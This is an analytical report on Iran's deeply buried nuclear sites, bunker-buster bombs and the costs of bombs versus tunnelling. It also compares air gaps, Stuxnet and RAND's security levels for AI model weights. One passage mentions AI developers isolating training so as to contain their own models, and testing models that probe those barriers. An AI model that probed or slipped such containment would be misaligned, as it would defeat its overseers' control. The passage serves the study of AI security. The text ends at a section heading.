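The Air Force intends the new weapon, the Next Generation Penetrator, to succeed the MOP. It asked industry in early 2024 for a warhead weighing less than 22,000 pounds that could land within 2.2 metres of its aim point nine times out of ten, even without GPS. It was also interested in adding a rocket motor. Applied Research Associates, an engineering company based in New Mexico, announced a 24-month contract in September 2025 to design and build prototypes. Boeing is working on the tail section that guides the bomb. On that schedule the prototypes would be ready around September 2027, so the bomb is unlikely to be used in the present war.

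It would not dig much deeper than the MOP. By Young's equation, a 22,000-pound bomb with the MOP's proportions would penetrate 7 per cent less far at the same speed. If a motor raised its impact speed from 305 to 500 metres per second, it would reach about 7.6 metres in medium-strength rock, compared with the MOP's 5. Neither depth is close to 80 metres. The requirements make more sense for a weapon that enters through a known weak point. Greater accuracy would help the bomb hit a shaft, and a motor could let the aircraft release it from further away. A lighter bomb could also suit the new B-21 bomber, which is smaller than the B-2. Iran would respond as it would to better planning, by removing or hiding the weak points, which does not require deeper digging.

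Press reports have also mentioned the GBU-43 Massive Ordnance Air Blast, or MOAB, as an option. It weighs about 21,600 pounds, most of it explosive, and its thin case cannot penetrate rock. The United States used it in combat once, in April 2017, against tunnels held by the Islamic State group in eastern Afghanistan. At Pickaxe Mountain, a MOAB could flatten buildings, machinery and exposed ventilation equipment, and some of its blast would enter any open tunnel. The U-bends would weaken that blast, and the mountain would protect the rooms from the blast outside.

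A MOAB is also dropped from the back of a slow cargo aircraft, so it suits places with weak air defences. Iran claimed to have shot down American drones on two successive days in November 2026, though nobody could verify this. Even if the aircraft got through, the tunnels would remain, and Iran could replace surface equipment or move it inside them.

### Ground raids

Unlike bombs, soldiers could see what is in the tunnels, place explosives next to it, and carry uranium away or confirm that there is none. Israel did something similar on a smaller scale in September 2024, when about 120 commandos landed by helicopter at an underground missile factory near Masyaf in Syria, planted explosives inside and left after about three hours.

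Iran would be much harder. Its nuclear sites lie far inside a large country that is at war and expects a raid, and troops at Isfahan would have to remove a lot of soil to enter. They would also need to know where the nuclear material was. According to the Arms Control Association, Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, testified in March 2026 that the agencies had high confidence that they knew its location. Three months later, the IAEA could not give a location. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, suggested that Iran could be using decoy containers, which would slow a search for the real ones. Iran could also divide the uranium among several sites, so that a successful raid on one would recover only part of it.

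### Talk of a nuclear strike

On 1 November 2026 the commentator Tucker Carlson wrote, without giving evidence, that the administration might be "within days" of a nuclear strike on Iran and was considering Pickaxe Mountain as the target. The White House replied that Carlson had "no insight into military planning" or into the president's thinking. Trump had said two weeks earlier that he would not use a nuclear weapon in the war. The White House had issued a similar denial in April after remarks by Vice President JD Vance, according to Middle East Eye's *White House denies it is considering using nuclear weapons in Iran*. The public evidence therefore suggests a rumour rather than a plan, but outsiders cannot rule out a plan because a president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's approval.

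Only a nuclear weapon in the American arsenal could plausibly crush the rooms through the rock. Cook mentions the new B61-13 bomb, which has a yield of up to 360 kilotons. Scaling up slightly from the National Research Council's calculations gives a surface explosion of that size an even chance of destroying a tunnel in granite about 130 metres down, so it could succeed at a depth of 80 metres but fail at 145. A bomb that got a few metres into the rock before exploding would be effective across the whole range of estimated depths.

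William Alberque, a former NATO official, described to Cook a hypothetical attack in which several MOPs would dig into the mountain ahead of a nuclear bomb, with "hopefully minimal fallout". The physics does not support that hope, because several MOPs might open a hole tens of metres deep at best. When the Council's figures are scaled down to 0.3 kilotons, the lowest yield usually attributed to the B61 family, even an explosion that small would stay contained only in a refilled hole about 80 metres deep.

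Alberque himself warned that a nuclear strike could push South Korea, Saudi Arabia or Turkey towards nuclear weapons and destroy the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Reid Pauly, a political scientist at Brown University, called the idea "catastrophically stupid". The attack might not eliminate the uranium, which could be at Isfahan or somewhere unknown. Iran would then have a motive to build a bomb and perhaps the material for one. Even without a nuclear strike, Iranian lawmakers and senior security officials had begun calling openly for a bomb by autumn 2026, which RFE/RL described as unthinkable a few years before.

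### The case for an inspected limit

An agreement could control what goes into a tunnel regardless of its depth, as one did at Fordow. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran stopped enriching uranium there for almost four years, cut the number of installed centrifuges from about 2,700 to 1,044 and gave IAEA inspectors regular access. Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow in November 2019, after the United States left the agreement in 2018.

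A comparable limit at Pickaxe Mountain would bar uranium and enrichment equipment, and let inspectors see the design and visit the rooms. The limit would be easiest to agree on before Iran finishes the site, because checking that a hall is empty is simpler than accounting for thousands of machines. CSIS concludes that a verifiable diplomatic solution is probably the only lasting one, since Iran has many other tunnels and bombing one would not change its ambitions. Grossi has said that strikes cannot destroy Iran's knowledge and capabilities.

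Inspectors at one mountain would not find a secret plant under another. The Carnegie Endowment says, however, that Iran's only known workable enrichment method uses large groups of centrifuges, and that rebuilding at a meaningful scale would produce signs intelligence agencies know how to detect. A small plant for enriching the existing 60 per cent uranium to weapons grade would be harder to spot, so any agreement would also have to account for that stockpile.

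Lack of trust is a bigger obstacle than the technical problems. According to CSIS, Iran has never answered the IAEA's requests for information about Pickaxe Mountain or for access to it. In the June 2026 memorandum, Iran promised to maintain "the current status quo of its nuclear program", but construction at the mountain continued rapidly. Iran could argue that pouring concrete is not nuclear activity, which is a reason to define such terms in any later agreement.

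Iranians also have grounds for suspicion. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* reports that Oman's foreign minister cited "substantial progress" after a third round of negotiations on 26 February 2026. The bombing began two days later. A government that expects to be attacked during or after negotiations has reason to keep a deep tunnel as insurance.

The June memorandum allowed 60 days to reach a final deal. Both sides violated the ceasefire and spent little of that time on nuclear issues, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Threatens Economic Warfare on Iran*. Trump said in June that Iran had "completely agreed" to inspections, but Tehran denied it, according to CBS News's *Trump says Iran "completely agreed" to nuclear inspections*. The 60 days ran out on 17 August without an extension. In mid-November Netanyahu called for an end to the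 Iranian threat "once and for all", and the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, was in Washington for talks.

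## Air-gapped networks as a defence against sabotage

The rock over the enrichment halls at Natanz did not protect the computers that ran the centrifuges. More than a decade before the 2020 explosion and 2021 power cut, saboteurs damaged the plant with malicious software now known as Stuxnet. Natanz already had the standard protection against such attacks, an air gap, which physically separates a computer network from the internet and other outside networks. AI developers are now adopting parts of the same defence for the systems they use to train their models.

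### What an air gap blocks and what still crosses it

An air gap stops remote attacks, such as logging in with a stolen password, exploiting a flaw in an online server, or sending new orders to malicious software already inside the network. RAND judges in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that off-the-shelf products and standard practice cannot defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

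No working site is completely closed, though. Staff and repair crews go in and out, engineers replace failed parts, and somebody has to carry in software updates on a disc or drive. The site also has to take in data and send out results. An AI training site has more of this traffic than an enrichment plant because it takes in huge amounts of text and code and its developers constantly change their software.

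Engineers can limit what crosses an air gap. A data diode lets information travel in only one direction, and staff can hold incoming files on a separate machine until they have checked them. Shielding helps contain the radio signals and sound that computers give off, which researchers have used to get data out of isolated machines at short range.

### How Stuxnet reached Natanz

Press reports attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially acknowledged it. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, reasoned that Stuxnet would have had to reach the control systems on a removable drive, perhaps carried by employees who did not know their own computers were infected.

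Suppliers may have been another route. The security company Symantec found that Stuxnet repeatedly tried to infect five industrial facilities in Iran over ten months. *Symantec Report Says That Stuxnet Malware Aimed At Five Iranian Facilities* (2011) presents this as a possible clue to how the malware got into Natanz. RAND cites one press account of hacked suppliers and another of a Dutch agent who helped the operation. Both could be right, since the attackers used more than one version of the software. In either case, the attack came through people or companies that Iran trusted.

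Stuxnet took over the controllers that set the speed of the centrifuge motors. In the attack sequence that analysts understand best, it sped the machines up for 15 minutes, returned them to normal, waited about 27 days and then slowed them down for 50 minutes. The top speed in its code was 1,410 revolutions per second, and Iran often ran its machines at 1,007. Stress in a spinning tube rises with the square of its speed, so the higher speed would have nearly doubled the stress and brought the aluminium close to breaking. Stuxnet also switched off the warnings that would have alerted operators. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) describes an earlier version, apparently active by late 2007, that secretly closed valves on some of the centrifuges.

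The air gap did make the operation harder. Nobody could steer Stuxnet once it had crossed, so its makers had to program the whole attack in advance. That required detailed knowledge of the plant, much as the bombing of Fordow did later. According to Albright and colleagues, if Natanz was the target, the makers knew about control equipment that even the IAEA had been unable to identify. Stuxnet also had to infect many computers to have a good chance of reaching the right removable drive. It spread far beyond its target, which made discovery more likely.

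### Centrifuges lost and time gained

The usual estimate is that Stuxnet damaged about 1,000 centrifuges, the number Iran removed and replaced in late 2009 or early 2010. Natanz had 8,692 installed at the peak in November 2009. Up to a tenth of such machines could fail in a normal year, so Stuxnet caused roughly an extra year's breakage within a few months.

Stuxnet probably damaged the centrifuges at Natanz, but this is not certain. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the motor-control devices that Stuxnet targeted, and they considered faulty manufacturing as another possible cause. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, supported the sabotage explanation in November 2010, when he said that hostile software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges".

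Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme vary because they measure different things, as do estimates for the 2025 bombing. Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew without visible delay, and production rose between November 2009 and February 2010. Albright's institute concluded in a 2011 update, quoted by the Iran Times, that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge programme at Natanz in 2010 and slowed its expansion, but had not held up the accumulation of uranium. The longest well-known estimate is 18 months to two years, which the New York Times reported in June 2012 from internal Obama administration estimates. It depends on how fast officials thought Iran would otherwise have advanced, which nobody can check.

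The institute also suggested that the loss might hurt Iran more than it seemed, because Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges of that type. Iran had already installed 9,000, lost 1,000 to routine failures and lost another 1,000 to Stuxnet, which would have left enough materials for 1,000 to 4,000 more. But by late 2013 it had about 18,000 installed, so either the estimate was too low or Iran found new supplies.

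### Did Iran adopt air gaps in response?

The control systems at Natanz were already offline when Stuxnet reached them. The common account that Iran isolated its nuclear networks because of Stuxnet therefore cannot be true of those systems.

Iran's documented response was mostly repair. A Western diplomat who had seen confidential IAEA reports said the Iranians had been able to "quickly replace broken machines", according to Israel National News. Some of the affected groups of centrifuges were still out of use in August 2010. That November, Iran briefly stopped enrichment at the plant without giving a reason. Albright and colleagues thought it might have been dealing with damage or removing the malware. Ahmadinejad said Iranian experts had taken steps to prevent another attack, but Iran has not published details of any new rules for drives, suppliers or staff.

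Iran's oil industry provides a better example of isolating networks in response to an attack. The BBC reported that in April 2012, after a different piece of malware struck the oil ministry, Iran disconnected its main export terminal on Kharg Island from the internet. This was an emergency measure at sites that had been online, and it is weak evidence about the nuclear programme.

### RAND's highest security level

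An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without paying to train it. In a 2024 report, RAND set out five levels of protection for weights, drawing on interviews with 32 experts. The highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), describes a system that could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

At SL5, weights that are not serving users stay on a completely isolated network, and RAND expects training to take place there too. Several people must approve anything that leaves, and the total may not exceed 50 gigabytes a month. Staff physically remove or disable USB ports, cameras, speakers and wireless equipment. Nobody works on the system alone, armed guards protect the area, and inspectors check every device about once a week. The developer writes its own software or gets it from an extremely reliable source.

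The monthly limit makes theft slow even if a thief gets past the reviewers. Removing a model with a terabyte of weights would take 20 months. A thief might need much less data, though, because compressed or partial weights can still work well. RAND therefore advises developers setting such limits to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller, which would cut the time to two months or less.

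A limit on outgoing data does not prevent sabotage. Stuxnet had to get into its target's network, and it was only about half a megabyte. RAND's report covers theft but not sabotage, while later work covers both. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for developers to hold all outside data in a separate staging area until they have screened it, because an attacker could hide harmful material in text or code that they later use for training. But it describes even the best available screening as "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries".

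An AI site also has industrial controls of the kind that Stuxnet attacked, including the computers that run its cooling and power equipment. A saboteur who gained access to them could stop training without touching the model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* says that such equipment needs more attention when the attacker is a capable state. If a developer isolated the training network but let a contractor manage the cooling over the internet, a saboteur could still stop training through the cooling system.

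### Why training is easier to isolate than a public service

A developer can train a model without giving the public access to the system. It can collect and check the data beforehand, carry it in and run the job with a limited staff. Where some training teaches models to use websites and other tools, the developer can supply saved pages and simulated tools. A well-isolated training run would therefore be hard to reach by remote cyberattack, one of the threats on which MAIM relies.

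A service with millions of users has to stay connected, so it constantly takes in text written by outsiders and sends information out. Attackers can train an imitation of the model on large numbers of its answers, or look for questions that make the surrounding software misbehave. The operator cannot have several people approve each reply. In 2024, RAND concluded that developers could not yet achieve SL5, and that serving models at that level would need new hardware that could run a model without releasing its weights.

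RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about a narrower kind of service. It proposes sites for running finished models, which it says developers could build now with proven technology. The sites would use data diodes and strict divisions between parts of the system, with limited connections, fixed software and few people allowed physical access. RAND recommends them for uses such as national security and emergency response, so the proposal does not solve the problem for a public chatbot.

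### What isolation costs

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would need tens of billions of dollars. Nevo, who also led RAND's 2024 study, wants the US government to own them and to begin with small pilots that run models but do not train them. The estimate does not separate the cost of security from the cost of an ordinary data centre, which can also reach tens of billions, so the added cost of isolation could be much smaller.

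The work would also take years. SecurityWeek's summary of RAND's 2024 report says that some measures could take five years to put in place. The task force behind the 2026 standard aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, so that a developer could switch to it within six months. It starts with buildings and chips because they are hard to change later. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at about Level 3, which RAND designed to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that on the present path SL5 will probably arrive only after AI can automate AI research.

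The cost of lost productivity is harder to estimate. Under the 2026 standard, programmers could not write and run code interactively on the machines that hold the weights, because all code there would first need testing and a digital signature. One of RAND's measures would delay any change to the code that controls access to the weights by at least 24 hours. Staff could not connect an outside device to fix an urgent fault, even if the whole system were down.

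The rules could also prevent a developer from training one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues would keep each protected set of machines in a single building and require staff to carry large amounts of data between buildings on encrypted drives. The standard gives the speculative example of couriers synchronising the sites once a day. Computers in a large training run normally exchange updates far more often, so the training method would have to change. A developer might have to choose between isolating its training and spreading it out to survive a physical attack.

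RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would reduce productivity the most. Some wanted to cut access to the weights to a few dozen people, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. They disagreed just as much about the benefits. Some thought Level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

### OpenAI's isolated training

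OpenAI has already paid some of these costs. In August 2026, after a breach involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it tightened its network controls to separate higher-risk work from the internet, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that a significant number of jobs remained paused until the company could move them to secured systems. If a company had spent $10 billion on chips that stay useful for five years, leaving them all idle during such a pause would waste about $5.5 million a day. The cost to OpenAI may have been lower, because some of its training already met the new standards and it could have used idle chips for other work.

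OpenAI says in "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026) that its frontier training now runs without live internet access. The stated purpose is to contain its own models, not to stop a foreign state. Some of the August changes fit that purpose. Campus Technology reports that the new controls also cover software that a model's output could compromise, and that OpenAI is investing in tests in which models keep probing the barriers with simulated attacks.

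The same barriers still give some protection against foreign hackers, who cannot reach the network directly over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues say that defences against a rogue model and a hostile state overlap substantially. But a network without live internet access is not necessarily air-gapped, because it may still connect to other company systems that are online. An attacker who broke into one of those systems could try to reach the network from there.

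### Rock and isolation compared

Rock protects a site from bombs and an air gap protects it from remote intrusion, so a site that faces both threats needs both defences. Attackers can get past either one by using the routes for whatever the site must let in. The bombs at Fordow went down ventilation shafts, and Stuxnet entered Natanz through the drives or suppliers that the plant needed to operate.

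Burial under rock is a more durable defence than an air gap because it does not depend on staff discipline. A single cable or unchecked drive can breach an air gap, so the operator has to keep enforcing the rules. An air gap also faces more potential attackers, since many intelligence services can recruit an employee or tamper with a delivery, while only the United States has the MOP and an aircraft to drop it.

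Neither defence stops an insider. RAND estimates that a top-tier state has a better than 80 per cent chance of success against an arbitrary target if it uses bribery or extortion, or gets its own candidate hired. The chance should be lower at a site with SL5's precautions, but those precautions also depend on trustworthy people. If two people must approve every sensitive action, for example, an attacker has to recruit both, or recruit one and deceive the other.

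Insiders can also carry information out in their heads. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away some valuable research ideas. Vetting is the main protection against disloyal staff, but Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private companies can vet people well enough without government help.

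## What bombs and tunnels cost each side

Jeanloz told NPR that digging deeper is cheaper than penetrating deeper, but gave no prices. American budget documents show much of what the MOP has cost. Iran has not published what it spends on tunnels, but the cost of civilian tunnels through hard rock gives a usable range. The comparison gives different results for a whole programme, for one more bomb or stretch of tunnel, and for time.

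### Developing and testing the bomb

In its budget request for fiscal 2011, the U.S. Air Force expected the project that included the MOP to cost $157 million. By the end of fiscal 2017, it had budgeted about $520 million to develop the bomb, according to a May 2017 budget exhibit. Boeing's share was $271 million. The Air Force then added $25 million for the smart fuze and related changes in fiscal 2018. A year later, it listed another $83 million for fiscal 2019 and 2020 and asked for $51 million more for 2021.

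These sums total almost $680 million, more than four times the first projection, without adjusting for inflation. Part of the increase paid for improvements the Air Force had not planned in 2010. But the total excludes DTRA's early technology work, bomb production, and all spending since 2021.

Test targets were one of the largest expenses. DTRA's work building and instrumenting them had cost $167 million by the end of fiscal 2017, about a third of the development money and twice the target value listed for that work. Divided among the 15 full-scale drops from B-2s between 2012 and 2017, that is about $11 million a drop, though some of the money must have gone to smaller tests. The attacker therefore pays for tunnelling too, but the price per metre can't be calculated because the exhibits omit the length of the tunnels and combine the costs of digging and instruments.

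### The price of one bomb

The American government has apparently never given an official unit price for the bomb, according to TWZ's *Pentagon Moves To Replace Weapons It Used In Operation Midnight Hammer*. Press reports have used both $3.5 million and $15 million without clear sources. The lower figure dates to at least 2012, when StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* applied it to an order for eight bombs.

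Better evidence comes from the Pentagon's August 2025 request for Congress to let it move $123 million to replace the MOPs it had dropped on Iran. If the money covers 14 replacements and nothing else, each costs about $8.8 million. Bloomberg Government's *Boeing on Tap for Contract to Replace Iran Raid's Bunker-Busters* (2025) also reported a contract of up to $123 million for 14 replacements.

In February 2026 the Air Force was finalising a deal with Boeing worth over $100 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon to Restock Massive Ordinance Penetrator Bombs Dropped by B-2s on Iran*. But the contract the Pentagon announced on 24 February was for $61.5 million, according to Chomsky's *U.S. Department of War signs $61.5 million Boeing contract*. It may be a first instalment, since it is exactly half of $123 million, which would fit a deal of over $100 million, but nobody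 has said so publicly.

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Air Force asks Boeing for more inertial and satellite-guided Massive Ordnance Penetrator* estimates that the contract could buy as many as 17 bombs at $3.5 million each. That is probably too many, because the contract may not include the steel warhead case, the heaviest part of the weapon. According to an Air Force document quoted in Trevithick (2026), *New GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator Parts Reverse Engineered From ATACMS*, the government owns the design of the case and buys cases competitively. Boeing owns the design of the tail kit, which guides the bomb.

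A reasonable estimate for the cost of one more bomb is $3.5 million to $8.8 million. The $15 million figure would make sense if it included a share of the development cost. For example, spreading $680 million over 50 bombs would add nearly $14 million to each.

### How many bombs are left

The size of the stockpile is secret. Forecast International's *With GBU-57s, U.S. Finally Deploys Weapon* (2025) estimated that the United States had 20 MOPs in 2015 and probably fewer than six after the June 2025 raid. The second number seems to be the first minus only the 14 bombs dropped on Iran, but the Air Force also dropped 11 MOPs in tests between late 2016 and 2024. If those had come out of the original 20, only nine would have remained for the raid, so the Air Force either counted its test bombs separately or bought more.

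Budget exhibits suggest it bought more. They list about $116 million for MOP procurement from fiscal 2016 to 2019, enough for 13 to 33 bombs at the prices above, if the money bought complete bombs. Trevithick also cites a 2024 Bloomberg report that a plant in Oklahoma was expanding to triple or quadruple annual output. The stock before the raid was therefore probably well above 20, and between a handful and a few dozen may have been left afterwards.

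It may have fallen again since. A headline in Army Recognition's *U.S. Lays Groundwork for GBU-76/B Bunker Buster Program to Replace GBU-57 MOP* reports that B-2s dropped MOPs on a Revolutionary Guard command bunker in Tehran, but does not give the number dropped.

The scarcity of MOPs can matter more to a planner than their price. The Air Force intends its current order of MOPs to be its last, and it keeps the bombs for possible wars with Iran and other countries. A bomb dropped on one mountain is unavailable for use against North Korea until it is replaced, and an $8.8 million replacement would not arrive quickly.

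### The raid and the study behind it

The August 2025 request included $10 million for lodging and about $6 million for small bombs and rockets, some of which American forces probably used elsewhere in the region. It did not cover the submarine's Tomahawks or the cost of flying the aircraft. Seven B-2s flying for 36 hours add up to about 250 flight hours, which would have cost about $38 million at $150,000 an hour, a figure often quoted in the press.

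Little of that was extra spending, because the Air Force pays its crews and mechanics whether or not they fly to Iran. CSIS's *$3.7 Billion* estimates that all American air operations in the first 100 hours of the 2026 war cost $125 million. The base costs were already in the budget, and CSIS added only 10 per cent for the faster pace. The B-2s cost about $2 billion each, including development, but the Air Force bought them for many missions.

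Nobody has published the cost of studying Fordow. If 20 people had worked on it for 15 years at $250,000 a year each, the study would have cost $75 million, not counting satellites or supercomputers. Those figures are assumptions, but they show that the study could have cost as much as the twelve bombs it helped to target. Its cost is also harder to spread across targets than the cost of developing the bomb, because a MOP designed with Iran in mind can also be used against a North Korean tunnel, while plans of Fordow's shafts are of little use at Pickaxe Mountain.

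### The price of a successor

The Air Force asked for about $169 million in fiscal 2027 for a prototype of the MOP's successor, now called the GBU-76/B, according to Defense Daily's *Next Generation Penetrator Designated GBU-76/B, USAF Conducting Market Research*. That one-year request exceeds the original cost projection for the MOP's entire development. Budget documents quoted by Trevithick (2026) in *Next Generation Penetrator Bomb Slated To Replace MOP Has Been Designated GBU-76* set the modest goal of "equivalent or better MOP performance".

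A lighter bomb might still save money on aircraft. TWZ's *GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator's Replacement Prototypes Just Ordered By USAF* points out that the B-21 can probably carry only one MOP, so repeating the June 2025 raid with B-21s would take twice as many bombers.

Getting substantially deeper would take a nuclear weapon. Congress provided $57 million for a prototype of a new nuclear bunker buster in fiscal 2026, after $39 million the year before. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Congress Funds Nuclear Bunker-Buster Prototype* reports an estimate of $353 million for the Air Force's part over the programme's lifetime. The agency that makes American warheads would have its own costs. These sums are small for a large gain in reach, but they don't reflect how hard such a weapon is to use.

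### What a tunnel costs

Two civilian tunnels show how widely prices in hard rock vary. Norway finished the 24.5-kilometre Lærdal road tunnel in 2000 for about 1.1 billion kroner, or about $5,000 per metre, which is roughly $10,000 after inflation. Switzerland spent about 12 billion francs on the Gotthard Base Tunnel, a railway tunnel that opened in 2016 and has 152 kilometres of tunnels, shafts and passages. That is about $80,000 per metre, including track, power and signalling.

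Iran's costs could be near the Norwegian figure or even below it, because its labour is cheaper and it has its own tunnelling industry, with experience of dams, metros and missile bases. But sanctions raise the price of imported machinery, secrecy slows the work, and a military tunnel needs things that a road tunnel does not.

The cost of a tunnel depends heavily on the rock. In sound granite, steel bolts and a layer of sprayed concrete may be enough to hold the roof, but broken or wet rock may need a thick concrete lining. In a tunnel with a cross-section of 60 square metres, enough for two lanes of lorries, a lining 40 centimetres thick takes up to 10 cubic metres of concrete per metre of tunnel. Crews working in broken or wet rock also have to stop more often to support the roof and pump out water.

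Other costs hardly change with depth. Each entrance needs blast doors and a reinforced portal, and the site needs fans, filters, generators and cooling equipment, whether a hall is 80 metres down or 130. A longer tunnel needs more cable and duct and somewhat stronger fans, but no additional blast doors.

Working underground has drawbacks that a price per metre does not include. Only a few machines fit at the end of a tunnel, and crews who use explosives have to leave after each blast until the fumes clear. Once the site is running, all its people and equipment have to pass through the same few entrances, and adding a hall is harder than putting up another building on the surface. Iran has spent six years on Pickaxe Mountain without any public evidence that the site has begun operating, so the delay may have hurt it more than the expense of digging.

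### Fifty more metres of rock

Builders driving a level tunnel into a hillside that slopes at 30 degrees gain 0.577 metres of cover (the tangent of 30 degrees) for each metre they dig. To add 50 metres of cover, they have to dig about 87 metres further (50 ÷ 0.577).

The extra tunnel would cost about $0.9 million at the Norwegian rate and $7 million at the Swiss one. A site with four tunnels, like Pickaxe Mountain, might have to extend all of them. The table also includes costs for two harder cases. Under flat ground, builders can gain depth only by digging downwards, and a ramp that descends one metre in ten has to be 500 metres long to reach 50 metres deeper. If the main hall already exists, they cannot lower it and have to dig another. Digging a hall 100 metres long, 15 wide and 8 high removes 12,000 cubic metres of rock, as much as digging 200 metres of tunnel.

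| Extra work | Length of tunnel, or its equivalent | At $10,000 per metre | At $80,000 per metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level tunnel under a 30-degree slope | 87 m | $0.9 million | $7 million |
| Four such tunnels | 348 m | $3.5 million | $28 million |
| Ramp under flat ground | 500 m | $5 million | $40 million |
| Replacement hall, without equipment | 200 m | $2 million | $16 million |

An attacker cannot at any price buy a bomb that reaches 50 metres deeper into rock, because nobody can build one. According to Young's equation, it would have to hit medium-strength rock at about ten times the MOP's speed or weigh nearly half a million tonnes.

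The nearest substitute is to drop several MOPs on one spot. If every bomb dug a full 5 metres, ten would get through the extra rock, at a cost of $35 million to $88 million. Four longer tunnels would cost $3.5 million to $28 million, so the attacker would spend between about $1.30 and $25 to offset each dollar of digging (the cost-exchange ratio). Both ends of this range understate the attacker's costs, because later bombs would add less depth than the first and carrying all ten would take at least five B-2s. The low end also combines the lowest bomb price with the highest tunnel price, which is Swiss.

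The $169 million requested in a single year for the successor would pay for 2 to 17 kilometres of tunnel. Jeanloz's claim holds comfortably for a defender who has a suitable mountain and has not yet dug the main hall.

### Where digging loses its advantage

An attacker who closes the entrances avoids the cost of penetrating the rock above the hall. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* puts the cost of a 1,000-pound bomb with a guidance kit at under $100,000, and that of a cruise missile with the same payload at $2.6 million. Aircraft must fly close to the target to drop the bombs, which was practical in 2026 only after American forces had destroyed much of Iran's air defence.

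The US Air Force has shown interest in this approach. *Tunnel Complexes in Visor*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the Air Force's research laboratory has asked industry for non-nuclear ways to deny an enemy the use of a command centre in a granite mountain "for some period of time". But the attacker has to keep paying for repeat strikes, so the approach is good value only if a temporary stoppage matters, as it would during a short war or just before the defender finished a weapon.

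The attack through Fordow's ventilation shafts used twelve bombs, together worth between $42 million and $106 million. Another 50 metres of rock overhead would have made little difference, and Iran would have done better to spend money on protecting the shafts than on digging deeper.

A mountain's height also limits how much rock can cover a tunnel. At Pickaxe Mountain, a level tunnel cannot have much more than 145 metres of cover, because the ground slopes down again beyond the summit. Governments can put a new enrichment plant almost anywhere, but they want command posts near the capital and missiles near their launch areas. Many strategic sites are therefore in or near cities, and moving them to a mountain may be impossible.

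Having many sites to threaten also favours the attacker, who develops a bomb once while every defender has to dig separately. If the MOP led governments to add 50 metres of cover at 100 sites, each with four tunnels, they would spend between $350 million and $2.8 billion, a range that includes the MOP's development cost. No evidence shows that governments have dug on this scale, and sites that were already deep enough had no reason to. Still, a bomb that costs more than the extra digging it causes at one mountain could cost less than the digging it causes at a hundred shallower sites.

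The United States may be able to afford even an unfavourable cost ratio. It spends roughly a hundred times as much on its armed forces as Iran does, so if it spent 25 dollars to offset each dollar Iran spent, it would still use a smaller share of its military budget than Iran would.

### Time

Drill-and-blast crews typically advance a few metres a day in hard rock. At three metres a day, the 87 metres in the example would take about a month, and at one metre a day about three months. Crews can work on several tunnels at once, so four tunnels would not necessarily take longer than one.

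The attacker needs years to produce new bombs and parts. The Air Force expects the first new MOP tail kits in January 2028, two and a half years after the raid, and Boeing has until May 2030 to complete its contract. Designing and certifying a different tail kit would take five years, according to the document that Trevithick quotes. The Air Force asked Boeing in August 2025 whether it would sell the rights to the existing design, and Boeing refused. Engineers copied one critical part with technology from an Army missile, which saved four years of design work. The prototype programme for the MOP's successor runs until September 2028, and production can start only after that.

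The defender has less of a time advantage when the site is new. Fordow took at least five years from the start of serious construction to enrichment, and an attack at any point could have destroyed that investment. An attacker that already has the weapons can also strike within days, as the United States did in June 2025.

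## What it would take to put a frontier AI cluster underground

Iran could put an enrichment plant inside a mountain partly because centrifuges are small and use little electricity. A frontier cluster's machines would also fit, but they need several hundred times as much power, nearly all of which becomes heat that must be removed.

Before the AI boom, a data centre typically covered 100,000 to 300,000 square feet (9,000 to 28,000 square metres). The largest AI sites now cover millions of square feet and need up to a gigawatt (Fortune, 2026). Meta's Hyperion site is four times the size of Central Park, according to a headline in Fortune's *Data centers* section. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has planned a five-gigawatt campus that could eventually use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). *Every data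 center we're tracking* lists a ten-gigawatt campus in Ohio, where the Japanese investment company SoftBank broke ground in March 2026.

The Ohio campus is on the site of a former uranium enrichment plant that drew about two gigawatts at its peak. The plant used gaseous diffusion, an older method that needs about 50 times as much electricity as centrifuges for the same enrichment. Centrifuges made it practical to hide enrichment in a mountain, but a frontier cluster's power demand is much closer to the diffusion plant's than to a centrifuge plant's.

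| | Enrichment hall, 3,000 centrifuges | One-gigawatt cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Power, nearly all released as heat | About 1.5 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Floor area for the machines | About 3,000 m² | About 23,000 m² |
| Life of the machines | Decades if well made | About 5 years |
| Outside connections | Modest power supply, ventilation, containers of uranium | High-voltage lines, cooling water, fibre, constant deliveries of equipment |

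The enrichment figures are rough estimates for a hall the size of Fordow, assuming that each centrifuge and its supporting equipment together use 500 watts and take up one square metre.

### Getting rid of a gigawatt of heat

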